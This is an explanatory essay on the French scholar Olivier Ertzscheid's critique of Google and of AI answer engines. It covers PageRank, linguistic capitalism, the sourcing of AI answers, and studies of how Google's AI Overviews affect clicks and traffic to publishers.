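# Olivier Ertzscheid's critique of ChatGPT and AI answers in search

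## Search engines, AI answers and Ertzscheid's earlier critique of Google

Olivier Ertzscheid (born 1972) is a French lecturer in information and communication sciences at the University of Nantes. He writes affordance.info, a blog about the web and the companies that run much of it. Scholars in his field, which is closely related to librarianship, study how people describe, store and find documents. He has criticised Google from that standpoint for nearly twenty years. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also written about programs that answer questions with text they generate.

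Ertzscheid's academic output is modest. His author page on Cairn.info, a French portal for scholarly journals, lists sixteen articles and three books (*Olivier Ertzscheid*). His blog is much larger, with more than 3,000 posts according to Waag's undated directory entry, *Affordance.info*. Many of the posts have nothing to do with search. *Pourquoi le 10 améliorable est la seule solution raisonnable et légitime*, from late November 2026, is about student protests. Ertzscheid also has a following among teachers. The Académie de Guyane's *Répertoire de synthèse sur les grands auteurs de l’info-com* (2016), a directory compiled by school librarians in French Guiana that begins with Melvil Dewey, lists him among the contemporary thinkers in information and communication studies.

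Before ChatGPT's release, Ertzscheid wrote a 2007 paper on search engines with two colleagues and contributed to a 2009 collective book on Google. After the release, he published a short book, *Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace* (2024), and a series of posts in 2026. His 22 July post was about Google's AI-written summaries. He published *L’Intelligence artificielle comme nécrotechnie* (2026) on 6 September, and on 20 September he reposted *La fable et le mythe* (2026), an essay that had first appeared in the review AOC in July.

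### From a list of links to a written answer

Respectable sources disagree, for example, about which river is the longest in the world. Most encyclopaedias list the Nile, at about 6,650 km. In 2008 Brazil's National Institute for Space Research measured both rivers and concluded that the Amazon was about 140 km longer. The result depends largely on where one puts each river's source and mouth.

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a question. Its crawlers, programs that fetch web pages, start from known addresses and follow links to new pages. The engine then builds an index that lists the pages containing each word, like the index at the back of a book. When someone asks for the longest river, the engine looks up "longest" and "river", gathers the matching pages and sorts them. Modern engines match on meaning as well as on exact words.

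Sorting is the hard part, because millions of pages may match. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, turned to links. Their algorithm, PageRank, gives each page a score that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it:

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links going out from page T, N is the number of pages in the index, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. So a page with forty outgoing links passes one fortieth of its score, times 0.85, to each page it links to. Since each score depends on other scores, the computer starts by giving every page the same score and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. Google now combines links with many other signals, such as how recent a page is and where the user is.

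A search about the river gives the user a page of titles and short extracts, perhaps with an encyclopaedia at the top and the Brazilian measurement some way down. That order favours the encyclopaedia, but the user can see who published each page, open both and compare how the measurements were made, though many may not do so.

A language model that answers from training alone does not consult web pages. During training, its developer runs it on an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Given the question about the river, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. "Nile" gets a high probability because it so often follows similar words in the training text.

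A good model may well add that some measurements favour the Amazon, but the user still sees a paragraph without sources. The model has no record of which document contributed what. If the user asks for a reference, the model generates it the same way as the rest of the answer, which is why chatbots have sometimes cited articles that do not exist. The user has to search elsewhere to check the answer.

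A retrieval-augmented answer combines the two methods. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, runs them, and picks passages from the resulting pages. It adds those passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model uses them to write a reply, usually with links to the pages. If the input includes both the encyclopaedia and the Brazilian institute, the reply might be "generally the Nile, though some researchers favour the Amazon".

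That is a real gain over the unaided model, but the answer can now go wrong at two points. The search may miss the Brazilian page, leaving the user with no sign that a dispute exists. Or the search may find the page and the model may summarise it badly, with a link that makes the bad summary look somewhat more credible. The user can check the pages shown but cannot see what the system left out or why the reply favours the Nile.

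Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the links on a results page, work this way, as does AI Mode, its conversational search. ChatGPT now also often runs a search before it replies. The term "answer engine" (*moteur de réponse*) covers any system that replies with text of its own, with or without links. The company that runs the system decides how noticeable the links are. In October 2026, Google rolled out several changes to make the sources in its AI answers more clickable, according to BDM's *Google veut rendre les liens plus visibles dans les AI Overviews* (2026).

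### The case against the list

Long before ChatGPT, Ertzscheid criticized the list of links itself. Ertzscheid, Gallezot and Boutin (2007) made this criticism most fully in *Perspectives documentaires sur les moteurs de recherche*, written when Google handled nearly 75% of searches in France and about half of those in the United States. They called this near-monopoly a problem in itself, however much Google helped people cope with too much information.

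They began with the origin of PageRank. In the 1960s and 1970s, Eugene Garfield built the Science Citation Index, which counts how often other articles cite a given article. PageRank applies this idea to the web, with links in place of citations. But a scientific article passes through editors and reviewers before anyone can cite it. The authors admit that this filtering is imperfect, but it limits how far the count can mislead. The web has no such filter, so anyone can make a link, and some people make them in bulk to push a site up the rankings.

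A citation count also means the same thing to everyone who uses it, whereas search engines offer relevance, which each user judges alone according to the task. Ertzscheid and colleagues called relevance ambiguous because it has no uniform definition, and they attributed a good deal of confusion among users to the deliberate opacity around it. Google had published the original PageRank, but not how much weight links carried in the overall ranking, and it had left parts of the newer algorithm unpatented. Even expert searchers therefore had to accept an element of chance in the results. Ordinary searchers were worse off because they typed a couple of keywords, rarely went past the first screen and hardly ever used the advanced options, so they "discovered" information more than they looked for it.

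The authors then argued that people had come to confuse authority with notoriety. Technorati, a search engine for blogs, let users filter results by "authority", but the filter only counted incoming links. A page on the Nile with many incoming links is well known, but the count does not establish that it is right. They saw the same confusion between crowds and influence, and between publicity and legitimacy.

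Much of the paper is about serendipity, the discovery of things one was not looking for. Garfield valued it in his own index, where a list of the papers that cite a given article can lead a reader into a field that no keyword would have suggested. The authors argued that search engines make money from the pleasure of such discoveries. When someone looks up a holiday destination, the engine uses millions of past queries to predict which sponsored link will draw a click, such as one for plane tickets. The user seems to come across the link by luck, and the engine earns money from the click. The authors cited two American studies, by Eszter Hargittai and Deborah Fallows, which found that most users did not know about paid placement and treated paid and unpaid results alike.

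The evidence for that confusion is decent. The further claim that search companies keep up the illusion on purpose rests mainly on the fact that they profit from it, which suggests intent but doesn't prove it. The paper contains no experiment of its own, and its strength is its analysis.

One of its examples reads differently now. Google's home page had a button, "I'm Feeling Lucky", that skipped the list of results and took the user straight to the top one. Almost nobody pressed it, but Marissa Mayer, a Google product manager, explained that users would miss it if it were removed, and called it a comfort button. Ertzscheid and colleagues saw it as an ornament meant to make searching feel serendipitous. In 2007, Google normally returned ten links, and going directly to one result was a decorative extra.

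They thought the plain list gave a very impoverished view of the web, and they liked engines that drew maps of results or sorted them into categories. They were keenest on sliders like the one in Yahoo's experimental tool Mindset, which let the user shift the results between commercial and non-commercial pages. They proposed adding several such controls, each for a separate property of a page. They also expected users to take back some control through shared bookmarks and search engines of their own making. That hope has not held up well. Kartoo, one of the map-drawing engines they liked, closed in 2010, and the bookmarking site Delicious stopped taking new entries in 2017.

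They granted that keeping an algorithm secret helps to protect the measure of relevance. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants openness, since site owners who know the formula can write their pages to suit it. So they asked for a debate about disclosing some of the workings or setting up independent observatories. Without that, they warned, the user would become the real object of the search.

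In the paper, Ertzscheid and his co-authors complained that PageRank borrowed a method from scientific publishing without its editors. This is nearly the opposite of describing ranking as an editorial choice by Google, which they did not do. They praised the way blogs linked back to one another and so led readers to new sources, and did not argue that the hyperlink was in decline. One might expect both arguments from a critic of Google. Gerlitz and Helmond (2013), in *The Like economy*, studied Facebook's social buttons, which came later, as part of the company's ambition to extend into the entire web.

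The 2007 paper contains an early version of the worry about enclosure. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were each starting to offer a single way to search three kinds of material: public web pages, the files on a person's computer, and intimate information such as email and shopping habits. People had kept these apart, but now one company could search them all and sell advertising alongside. The authors also observed that almost any digital trace, even a few lines of chat, now counted as a document. In 2009, Ertzscheid published an article titled "Human Beings as Documents" in the journal *Hermès*.

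In the same year, the three co-authors joined ten other contributors in the book *L'entonnoir* ("The Funnel"; Araszkiewiez, Boutin and colleagues, 2009). In the book's flyer, the contributors criticised Google as people who used it every day. They acknowledged its appeal and efficiency, and asked how to reconcile these with individual autonomy and democratic decision-making.

### Linguistic capitalism

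In 2007 Ertzscheid and his colleagues studied advertising with a focus on clicks. Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, focused on words instead. He introduced the term "linguistic capitalism" in *Le Monde diplomatique* in November 2011, as Guillaud (2026) recalls in *Dans le capitalisme des mots*, a review of Kaplan's recent book *Dealers de mots*.

The basic transaction is an auction. Suppose that someone types "Nile cruise", that three travel firms want to advertise beside the results, and that there is room for two. Each firm has told Google the most it will pay for a click, and Google has given each advertisement a quality score, partly for how likely people are to click on it. In a simplified version with invented figures, Google multiplies the two:

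| Firm | Highest bid per click | Quality score | Bid × quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €4 | 5 | 20 | Second place, pays about €2.40 |
| B | €3 | 8 | 24 | First place, pays about €2.50 |
| C | €2 | 6 | 12 | No place |

Each winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the firm below. Firm B needs a product of 20 to match firm A, so it pays 20 divided by 8, or 2.50. The auction takes a fraction of a second and runs again with the next search. A search for "longest river" would bring in very little, because hardly anyone has something to sell to the person searching.

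Kaplan (2014), in *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation*, wrote that several million of these auctions took place every minute and called the result the first global linguistic market. Kaplan traces Google's history through two algorithms. The first matched pages to queries and made the company popular. The second priced keywords and made it rich, with revenue of 50 billion dollars in 2012.

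His theoretical claim is that this is an economy of expression, not of attention, as most people would have said. Google gains when people write in ways it can process and sell, and it mediates their writing whenever it completes or corrects what they type. The 2011 article already dealt with the effect on language. *Réseaux de savoirs* (2018) cites it for its analysis of "entropic" processes in the way Google's search engine works on language, where entropy means the opposite of differentiation. According to Guillaud, Kaplan argues in the recent book that the corrections follow the market value of the expressions they produce. The auctions are beyond dispute, but this link between corrections and market value is harder to establish, because a company that only wanted to guess the intended word would correct most of the same misspellings.

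The catalogue summary of Ertzscheid's 2024 book uses the term "linguistic capitalism" without naming Kaplan, and links it to a language that has itself become an industrial product. Kaplan started in 2011 with a trade in words that people typed for their own purposes. By 2024 Ertzscheid was applying the term to machines that produce the text themselves, and asking whether a "class struggle" over language was coming.

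## The authority of a single answer and the loss of sources

Ertzscheid argued against chatbots as a source of information in several texts over several years. His argument is roughly that a language model handles the statistics of words and not their meaning, and blends so many documents that nobody can trace a sentence back to any of them, so readers cannot check it. He argues that the company running the model then gains authority over what people read and, eventually, over what they do.

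The point about tracing sources goes back to the early debate on ChatGPT. Lyonel Kaufmann, a Swiss history educator, copied two passages about the chatbot onto his website without naming their author. They probably come from *GPT-3 : c'est toi le chat*, an essay by Ertzscheid in AOC, but Kaufmann's post does not confirm this.

The author writes that Google displays links that lead to knowledge, Wikipedia displays knowledge that creates links, and ChatGPT offers knowledge without links and links without knowledge. The author calls this "une éditorialisation ivre", a drunken kind of editing that keeps undoing and redoing its own work. If this is Ertzscheid, his complaint had changed since 2007, when he and his colleagues objected that the web had no editors. Here he objects to constant editing that leaves no record.

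The other passage uses the image of a palimpsest, a parchment that a scribe has scraped and reused, with traces of the older writing still showing. On Google, the older texts are visible through the links on the page, and on Wikipedia through the page history. If someone changes the Nile's listed length from 6,650 km to 6,800 km, Wikipedia keeps the old version and records the date and the account that made the change, so anyone can compare the two versions. Ertzscheid writes that ChatGPT's palimpsest is impossible to audit, trace or verify.

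This is rather kind to Google, because a list of links shows which pages the engine chose but not why it chose them. That secrecy was one of the main complaints in the 2007 paper. Wikipedia's history often shows both the choices and the reasons, since editors can explain their changes, but ChatGPT showed neither in its first months.

Critics of answer engines often add that a single fluent text hides the disagreements among its sources. Ertzscheid doesn't make that argument in the two passages, though it follows easily, since readers can't notice disagreements among sources they can't see.

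### Statistics in place of meaning

The catalogue summary of Ertzscheid's 2024 book describes "artificial intelligence" as a misnomer for "artefacts" that replace meaning with statistics. Unlike "intelligence", the word "artefact" draws attention to the manufacturer, because an artefact is a manufactured object. Ertzscheid used "artefact" again for generative AI in his July 2026 AOC essay.

The premise fairly describes how developers first train a language model, though they now also train it in other ways, such as rewarding correct answers, so training is no longer only a matter of prediction. But the phrase "in place of meaning" suggests the stronger claim that a machine built this way cannot deal with what the words are about.

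François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher in Geneva, took the opposite view from the start. In an opinion piece in the Swiss newspaper Le Temps (2023), he wrote that methods of this kind were the only ones able to extract meaning from complex natural signals, for example by finding the people in a photograph, the words in a recording, or the feelings and actions in a text. A few months later, in an interview with the magazine Nota (2023), he addressed the objection that ChatGPT only writes word by word. ChatGPT produces one word after another, whereas AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, explicitly works through possible futures and picks the best. Fleuret argued that this does not show that ChatGPT begins a sentence with no idea of what it will talk about.

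Later events have supported Fleuret's view. By late 2026 AI systems had proved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These proofs cannot have been in the training text, because nobody had written them. A proof fails if one step out of several hundred does not follow, however natural the wording, so a system that merely strung likely phrases together would not have succeeded. Ertzscheid does not belittle what the models can do either, and wrote on 6 September 2026 that people could no longer dismiss alarming AI feats as storytelling for investors.

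A defender of the premise could argue instead that words mean something only when a person uses them to tell another person something and can answer for it. Mathematics would then be a poor test, since it is the one field where following formal rules can be enough. This is a respectable position, and philosophers have argued over versions of it since at least John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980. But if a machine can lack meaning in this sense and still prove a famous theorem, its lack of meaning is no reason to expect a wrong answer about the Nile.

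If the premise is false, less of the argument fails than one might expect. If a hydrologist who knew everything about both rivers pushed unsigned notes under your door, the notes would be meaningful and probably right, but you still could not tell who wrote them, whose measurements they relied on or what a rival would reply.

Mathematics is again an exception, because a proof contains everything a competent reader needs to check it, whoever wrote it. A reader who is told the length of a river, however, depends on somebody having measured it. The models' best achievements are therefore in the field where sources matter least. They seriously weaken the claim about statistics but don't affect the complaint about sources.

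Emily Bender, an American linguist and a prominent critic of language models, defended sources on grounds beyond accuracy. After AI Overviews produced a run of absurd answers in the United States, Bender (2024), in *Information is Relational*, objected to the common picture of information as a set of facts that simply exist in the world. She argued that information is relational and that no source is self-evidently reliable. On this view, a reader also needs to see where a text stands among others, and a summary can remove that context even when it repeats the text faithfully.

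A later failure of AI Overviews fits her point. The SCP Foundation is a website where volunteers write horror stories in the form of case files from an imaginary agency. The news site Futurism found at least 20 cases in which Google's summaries presented these stories as fact, according to AInauten's *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*. One story is about a toaster and uses the first person as a gimmick. The AI Overview also used the first person, and it presented the accounts of invented victims as real events. A visitor to the site itself would have had a good chance of noticing that it was fiction. These cases don't show how often such errors occur among the enormous number of summaries that Google produces.

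### Answers that come with links

The description of answers as "untraceable" is now the least accurate part of the early criticism. In lecture slides from 2025, Robert Viseur of the University of Mons in Belgium notes that systems which search before they write can often cite the pages they used. An updated criticism has to address answers that include links.

A link in an AI answer shows that the system fetched a page, but not that the page supports the answer. If an answer says "The Nile is generally considered the longest river" and links to an encyclopaedia, the reader has to open the page to check that it supports the sentence. If the model drew on its training for part of the answer, no link can show that, and these systems have nothing like Wikipedia's page history. Even Fleuret, who is not hostile to these systems, conceded in Le Temps that their inner workings after training are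 essentially incomprehensible.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested the sourcing of AI answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

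They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged roughly 35%.

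These figures support Ertzscheid in one respect. Bad sourcing was more common than factual errors, so the two are separate problems, and making answers more accurate would not by itself fix the sourcing. But the models date from mid-2025, which is old in this field, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to today's systems. News is also a hard subject because the facts change daily. The graders worked for organisations whose articles the assistants use, so they had a stake in the result.

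Ertzscheid's argument compares AI answers with ordinary search, and the biggest gap in the evidence for it is that nobody gave the same questions to people with an ordinary list of links. Settling the comparison would require knowing how often people with ten links and three minutes end up with a wrong idea, or with a right one but no memory of where it came from. That may happen often too.

Position Zéro's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude ne citent pas les mêmes sites* (2026) reports on a smaller study, which compared the sites cited in 960 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Nearly 73% of the cited sites appeared in only one of the four. So a user who opens every link in a ChatGPT answer sees a selection that users of the other three mostly don't. The answers themselves may still agree, since two systems can give the same length for the Nile and cite different pages. Position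 Zéro writes for people who want their sites to rank well, and the selection of sites matters more to them than the content of the answer.

Arcep, France's telecoms regulator, has reached a conclusion close to Ertzscheid's without using his theory of language. Arcep (2026) describes an AI agent that selects, rewords and organises information and gives one answer in natural language, which limits users' direct access to the original sources. People also have less reason to go from link to link. Arcep calls these services a new gateway to the internet, comparable to internet providers and large platforms. The comparison matters because Arcep enforces the rules that stop providers from favouring some traffic over others. In the full report, Arcep treats the open internet as a principle that extends beyond the network itself, and considers both progress in source transparency and its limits.

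These problems would exist even if the answers were correct, just as an internet provider that blocked half the web would be a problem even if the other half were excellent.

### Ranking pages and writing answers

In his 2024 book, Ertzscheid writes that the industry's leaders, "from Zuckerberg to Musk", now aim to let robots tell us what to do, what to say and where to look, and no longer to let people talk to each other or even to robots.

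Part of this criticism repeats an old complaint about Google, which already directed people's attention by putting some pages first, kept its method secret, and learned from its users' queries. In his July essay, Ertzscheid describes an "insincere" feedback loop in which people collectively teach the machines much more than the machines can give back to each of them. Much the same was true of the search engines described in the 2007 paper.

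Viseur points out that generative search engines take their results from Google or, more often, from Microsoft's Bing. The ranking therefore still determines which pages the model receives. The company that writes the answer then makes further choices, and when that company is Google, it controls both the ranking and the answer.

AI search engines now write text as well as ranking pages. When Google listed an encyclopaedia first, the claim that the Nile was the longest river came from the encyclopaedia, and Google only claimed that the page was relevant. In an AI answer, the sentence comes from the company's own product and may not exist anywhere else. The difference is clearest in what gets left out. A search engine can push the Brazilian measurement down to the third page, where a persistent user will still find it. An answer engine can omit the measurement, or keep it and cast doubt on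 it by adding "some researchers claim", a qualification that ranking cannot add.

The change had begun by 2014, when Google started displaying short extracts from web pages above its list of results. Many users took the extract as the answer and looked no further. But the words still came from a named site, so users could attribute any error to it.

A company that writes the answer itself is also easier to blame. Google could always respond to complaints about a bad page by saying that someone else wrote it, but it can't say that as easily about its own summary. This is an advantage of answer engines over lists of links, at least where courts and regulators make use of it, and it counts against the view that these companies' power is becoming harder to hold to account.

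On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and gave OpenAI four months to comply, as Lellouche (2026) reported in *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés*. The designation in effect puts a company that writes answers in the same legal category as one that ranks pages. Services in this category must assess the risks they pose, including to public debate, and submit to independent audits.

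OpenAI says that ChatGPT now handles the equivalent of 20% of Google's queries, though Ogouchi (2026), in *ChatGPT atteint déjà 20 % du volume de recherche de Google*, asks whether the two companies count queries in the same way. Google introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, two years after the United States, according to Lellouche (2026) in *Google AI Overviews*. The following month, Guémart wrote in *Que changent les "AI Overviews" de Google pour les internautes ?* that Google had imposed their adoption.

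People can consult a chatbot often without believing everything it tells them. Ertzscheid's July essay explains why they might defer to it anyway. He argues that the constant availability of computing now matters more than how much machines can compute, and that this availability brings what he calls availability bias. Psychologists use the term for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ertzscheid extends it to the habit of turning to whatever is closest to hand. In his account, people turn to the assistant first and rely less on colleagues, rules, negotiation and trust.

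On this account, a chatbot can gain authority just by being quicker to ask than a colleague, even if no one trusts it more. This seems the most convincing version of Ertzscheid's claim about power, partly because it doesn't depend on the models performing poorly. If anything, it gets stronger as they improve. Researchers could test it by following what people in an office or classroom do before and after they get an assistant.

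### The people a list serves badly

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, a New York Times article excerpted on the research blog beSpacific praised the chatbot for answering in plain language instead of returning links like a search engine, and for explaining ideas in a way people could understand.

For some people a single answer is much more than a convenience. A recent immigrant who reads French slowly might want to know whether a tax form applies to her. A search gives her an official page in legal prose, a forum thread from years ago and several advertisements. An answer engine can explain the rule in her language, and she can ask what a term means, which she can't do with a list of links. Someone who uses a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud to blind people, may also prefer one paragraph to ten cluttered pages.

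Ertzscheid's own earlier work supports this side more than one would expect. The 2007 paper described searchers who rarely got past the first screen of results. A reader who opens both pages about the river and compares the measurements was never typical. For many people, the alternative to an AI answer is a quick read of the first link.

However, the woman with the tax form would also struggle to notice a mistake. To check the answer, she would need the official page, which she had already found too hard to understand. A link helps her little unless the system can also take her to the right sentence and explain it. This is more a design problem than a problem of principle, and a company could solve it if it wanted to.

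Samira Ouardi (2026) argues in *Habiter le tiers sociotechnique* that the danger of language models lies less in their errors than in the loss of the detours, delays and dead ends through which people learn. Good links would not resolve this objection. A student trying to understand how rivers are measured probably does need to spend an afternoon on such detours, but someone with a tax form due on Friday does not.

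## What AI answers do to links and publishers

If an AI answer explains a tax rule well enough, the person who asked never opens a web page. The tax office can accept this because the state funds its website regardless of traffic. But a newspaper with an article on the same rule loses income, because it depends on advertisements on the page and on visitors who later subscribe.

A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening any of the sites found. Such searches are older than AI. Google has long displayed the weather and exchange rates above its links, and few people want to visit a website to convert dollars into euros. AI Overviews do the same for questions that used to take an article. In his slides *Internet du zéro clic*, Jürg Tschirren of the Swiss broadcaster SRF gives the example of a search about red wine on a carpet. Google tells the user to blot it and then try sparkling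 water, or a solution of white vinegar and detergent, so the user has no reason to read further.

### Cronos and his children

On 22 July 2026, the day AI Overviews arrived in France, Ertzscheid published a post titled *Google AI Overviews : Cronos dévorant ses enfants ?* ("Cronos devouring his children?"). In Greek myth, Cronos overthrows his father, then learns that one of his own children will overthrow him, so he swallows each at birth. His wife Rhea hides the youngest, Zeus, and gives Cronos a stone wrapped in cloth instead. Zeus grows up, forces Cronos to vomit up the other children alive, and defeats him.

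The title casts Google as Cronos. The children are most naturally the websites that grew up on visitors from Google. Spelled out, the comparison amounts to this:

1. Publishers let Google copy their pages into its index because Google sends them readers.
2. Google now uses those pages to write an answer of its own, which it places above the links.
3. Readers who are happy with the answer don't click, and the publisher loses the income that paid for the page.
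4. Publishers with less income produce fewer pages, and in the end Google has less to summarise.

The first three steps are the news industry's usual complaint. The fourth makes the myth apt, because it describes a parent destroying its own line rather than just a strong company taking from weak ones. It is also the hardest step to establish, because Google needs somebody to publish but doesn't need any particular newspaper. A detergent maker will publish advice on wine stains for free, but hardly anyone except a local paper will send a reporter to a council meeting. If the fourth step holds anywhere, it will hold first for local news.

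Cronos also acts out of fear, and that part of the comparison fits Google rather well. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, puts Google's share of the search market at about 90% but describes growing competition from generative AI tools that many people now use as search engines. If Google had kept its plain list of links, some users would probably have left for ChatGPT, and publishers would have lost those visits anyway. The old Google may therefore be the wrong baseline for judging AI Overviews.

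The question mark in the title leaves open whether the comparison holds, and in the myth the children eventually defeat Cronos. Julien Cadot took a similar view of his own publication, the French technology site Numerama, that same morning. In *Numerama va disparaître*, Cadot (2026) wrote that the site would almost certainly disappear from Google's results, but he ruled out its disappearing from the web.

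### The launch in France

Google brought AI Overviews and AI Mode to much of Europe in 2024 and 2025, before launching them in France. Sébastien Missoffe, who runs Google in France, told the news agency AFP that regulatory hurdles had delayed the French launch and that Google believed it had cleared them, according to Shopifreaks' *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France* (2026).

The regional daily Ouest-France revealed Google's plan to launch AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 29 June (Imperatrice, *Adieu les sites web*, 2026). Google sent publishers its terms in early July, apparently without a launch date. On launch day, three trade bodies for online publishing and advertising, the CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, complained in *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that they had learned of the launch at the same time as the public. They said they would work together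 to document the effects and obtain guarantees.

By August some publishers were preparing lawsuits, as mind Media (2026) reported. In early November the three bodies, joined by the FNPS for the specialist press and the SEPM for magazines, complained to the European Commission. They object to the conditions of the French launch and to its effects on publishers, according to Position Zéro's *AI Overviews* (2026).

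### How many clicks disappear

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which published *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* in July 2025. Pew used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, with their consent. The records contained nearly 69,000 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

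Users clicked an ordinary link on 8% of results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of the pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Platformer's *The Google study that told us what we already suspected* summarized the findings as clicks falling by half.

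Suppose people run 100,000 searches. At a click rate of 15%, all the sites on the results pages together receive 15,000 visits. At 8% they receive 8,000, and the links inside the summaries bring perhaps another 1,000, shared among the cited sites. Google began making those links more visible in October, but even if the changes tripled the clicks on them, the sites would recover only 2,000 of the lost visits.

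However, Pew compared different searches, and Google decides which ones get a summary. In Pew's data, Google showed a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types "Le Monde" wants the newspaper's site and will click, but someone who types a long question about the Nile may want only a number. Even without a summary, they might have read it in the extract under the first link and left without clicking.

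An invented example shows how much this can matter. In it, people click on 20% of 1,000 short searches and 5% of 1,000 long ones. Google shows summaries on 10% of the short searches and half of the long ones, and the summaries have no effect on clicking. The 600 pages with a summary then get 45 clicks, or 7.5%, and the 1,400 pages without one get 205, or 14.6%. This is almost exactly the gap Pew found, but here it comes entirely from summaries appearing more often on long searches.

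Ruling this out requires removing the summaries at random, as in the field experiment that Agarwal (2026) describes in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. Participants installed a Chrome extension that randomly gave them either standard Google with AI Overviews or a version without them. The two groups should therefore have asked a similar mix of questions, so a difference in clicks must come from the summaries.

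CPA, GESTE and SPIIL cite figures from this experiment, by researchers at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised zero-click searches by 34.5%. If each search leads to at most one click, the two percentages are consistent when about 54 in 100 searches end without a click in the version without summaries and about 72 in 100 do so with them.

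AI Overviews greatly reduce clicks. The effect is somewhat smaller than the 47% drop calculated from Pew's rates, as we would expect if the type of question explained part of Pew's gap. But the two studies also have different users and counting methods, so the difference may mean little.

The table applies both results to 100,000 searches, starting from Pew's 15%, for a site that normally receives a fifth of all clicks. It excludes links inside the summaries.

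| Summaries appear on | Fall in clicks when they appear | Visits to all sites | Visits to this site | Visits this site loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No searches | – | 15,000 | 3,000 | – |
| All searches | From 15% to 8% (Pew) | 8,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| All searches | 39.8% (experiment) | 9,030 | 1,806 | 1,194 |
| 18% of searches | From 15% to 8% (Pew) | 13,740 | 2,748 | 252 |
| 18% of searches | 39.8% (experiment) | 13,925 | 2,785 | 215 |

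How often Google displays a summary matters far more here than the choice of study, which makes little difference. The 18% figure dates from March 2025. A site that answers long questions is close to the upper rows, while one that people look up by name is closer to the lower ones.

The experiment used a Chrome extension, and these generally don't run on phones, where people do much of their searching. Volunteers who install one may not search like everyone else. The experiment also can't show what happens over several years if people get used to summaries and stop expecting to visit websites.

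In another experiment, with 1,100 users, people clicked less and were less satisfied when researchers made them use AI Mode, according to Position Zéro's *Une étude teste Google avec et sans IA* (2026). The drop in satisfaction weakens the argument that a better service justifies the loss of clicks. Still, people who choose AI Mode for a long and complicated question may like it better than people who have to use it for everything.

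### French traffic since July

French publishers feared losing 30% of their traffic, according to Shopifreaks. Several English-language publications had reported losing about half of their search traffic.

In *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (2026), the media researcher Nikos Smyrnaios looked for that shock in monthly traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for seven French and six British general news sites. The British sites serve as a comparison because Google had introduced AI Overviews in Britain in 2024. If the French launch did sudden damage, the French sites should have lost traffic relative to the British ones after July. Smyrnaios found no such break, but he did find a collapse in traffic across online journalism, which he called an "hécatombe".

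This is bad for publishers, but it also weakens the simplest version of their case. If French sites were losing readers along with British ones, the main reason cannot be a feature that had existed in France for only a few weeks. People may have moved to chatbots or video, or may be avoiding the news, and Similarweb's totals cannot separate these causes.

The absence of a break is also consistent with the experiment. If a newspaper gets 40% of its readers from search and loses about 8% of those visits, as in the table's lower rows, its total traffic falls by about 3%. That is too small a drop to detect in a monthly estimate during the August holidays. Smyrnaios published on 14 October, less than three months after the launch, and the effect could grow as Google shows summaries on more searches.

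Advertising data are no clearer. Pubstack, which sells advertising technology to publishers, found that the number of advertising slots French sites could sell fell faster in August, when revenue per thousand page views was already under pressure. Its manager for France and Belgium said it was too early to blame AI Overviews. His caution is more believable because he had a commercial interest in blaming them, since his customers are worried publishers.

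Bérengère Farcot of the Swiss newspaper Le Temps told mind Media that the click rate on news queries had fallen by 40% since AI Overviews arrived in Switzerland in March 2025, while the paper's total audience had stayed stable. If such queries supplied a tenth of the paper's visits, for example, it would lose 4% of its visits, which a good newsletter might make up. A site that publishes recipes or practical advice and gets most of its readers from Google has much less other traffic to offset a similar drop in clicks.

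### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson called Pew's study flawed and its sample of queries unrepresentative. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published a company blog post titled *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that total clicks to websites had stayed roughly stable over the year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits after which the user does not quickly return to the results.

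Reid's first claim can be true even if every summary reduces clicks, because people may search more. In the lower rows of the table, clicks per search fall by around 8%, so about 9% more searches would restore total clicks. Google has also designed its search to encourage more and longer questions. In the WNYC radio programme *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Reid describes a larger search bar with AI suggestions that help users phrase their questions.

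But newspapers could have lost clicks to shops and discussion forums even if the total for the whole web was stable. Reid gave no breakdown by type of site and no figures that an outsider could check.

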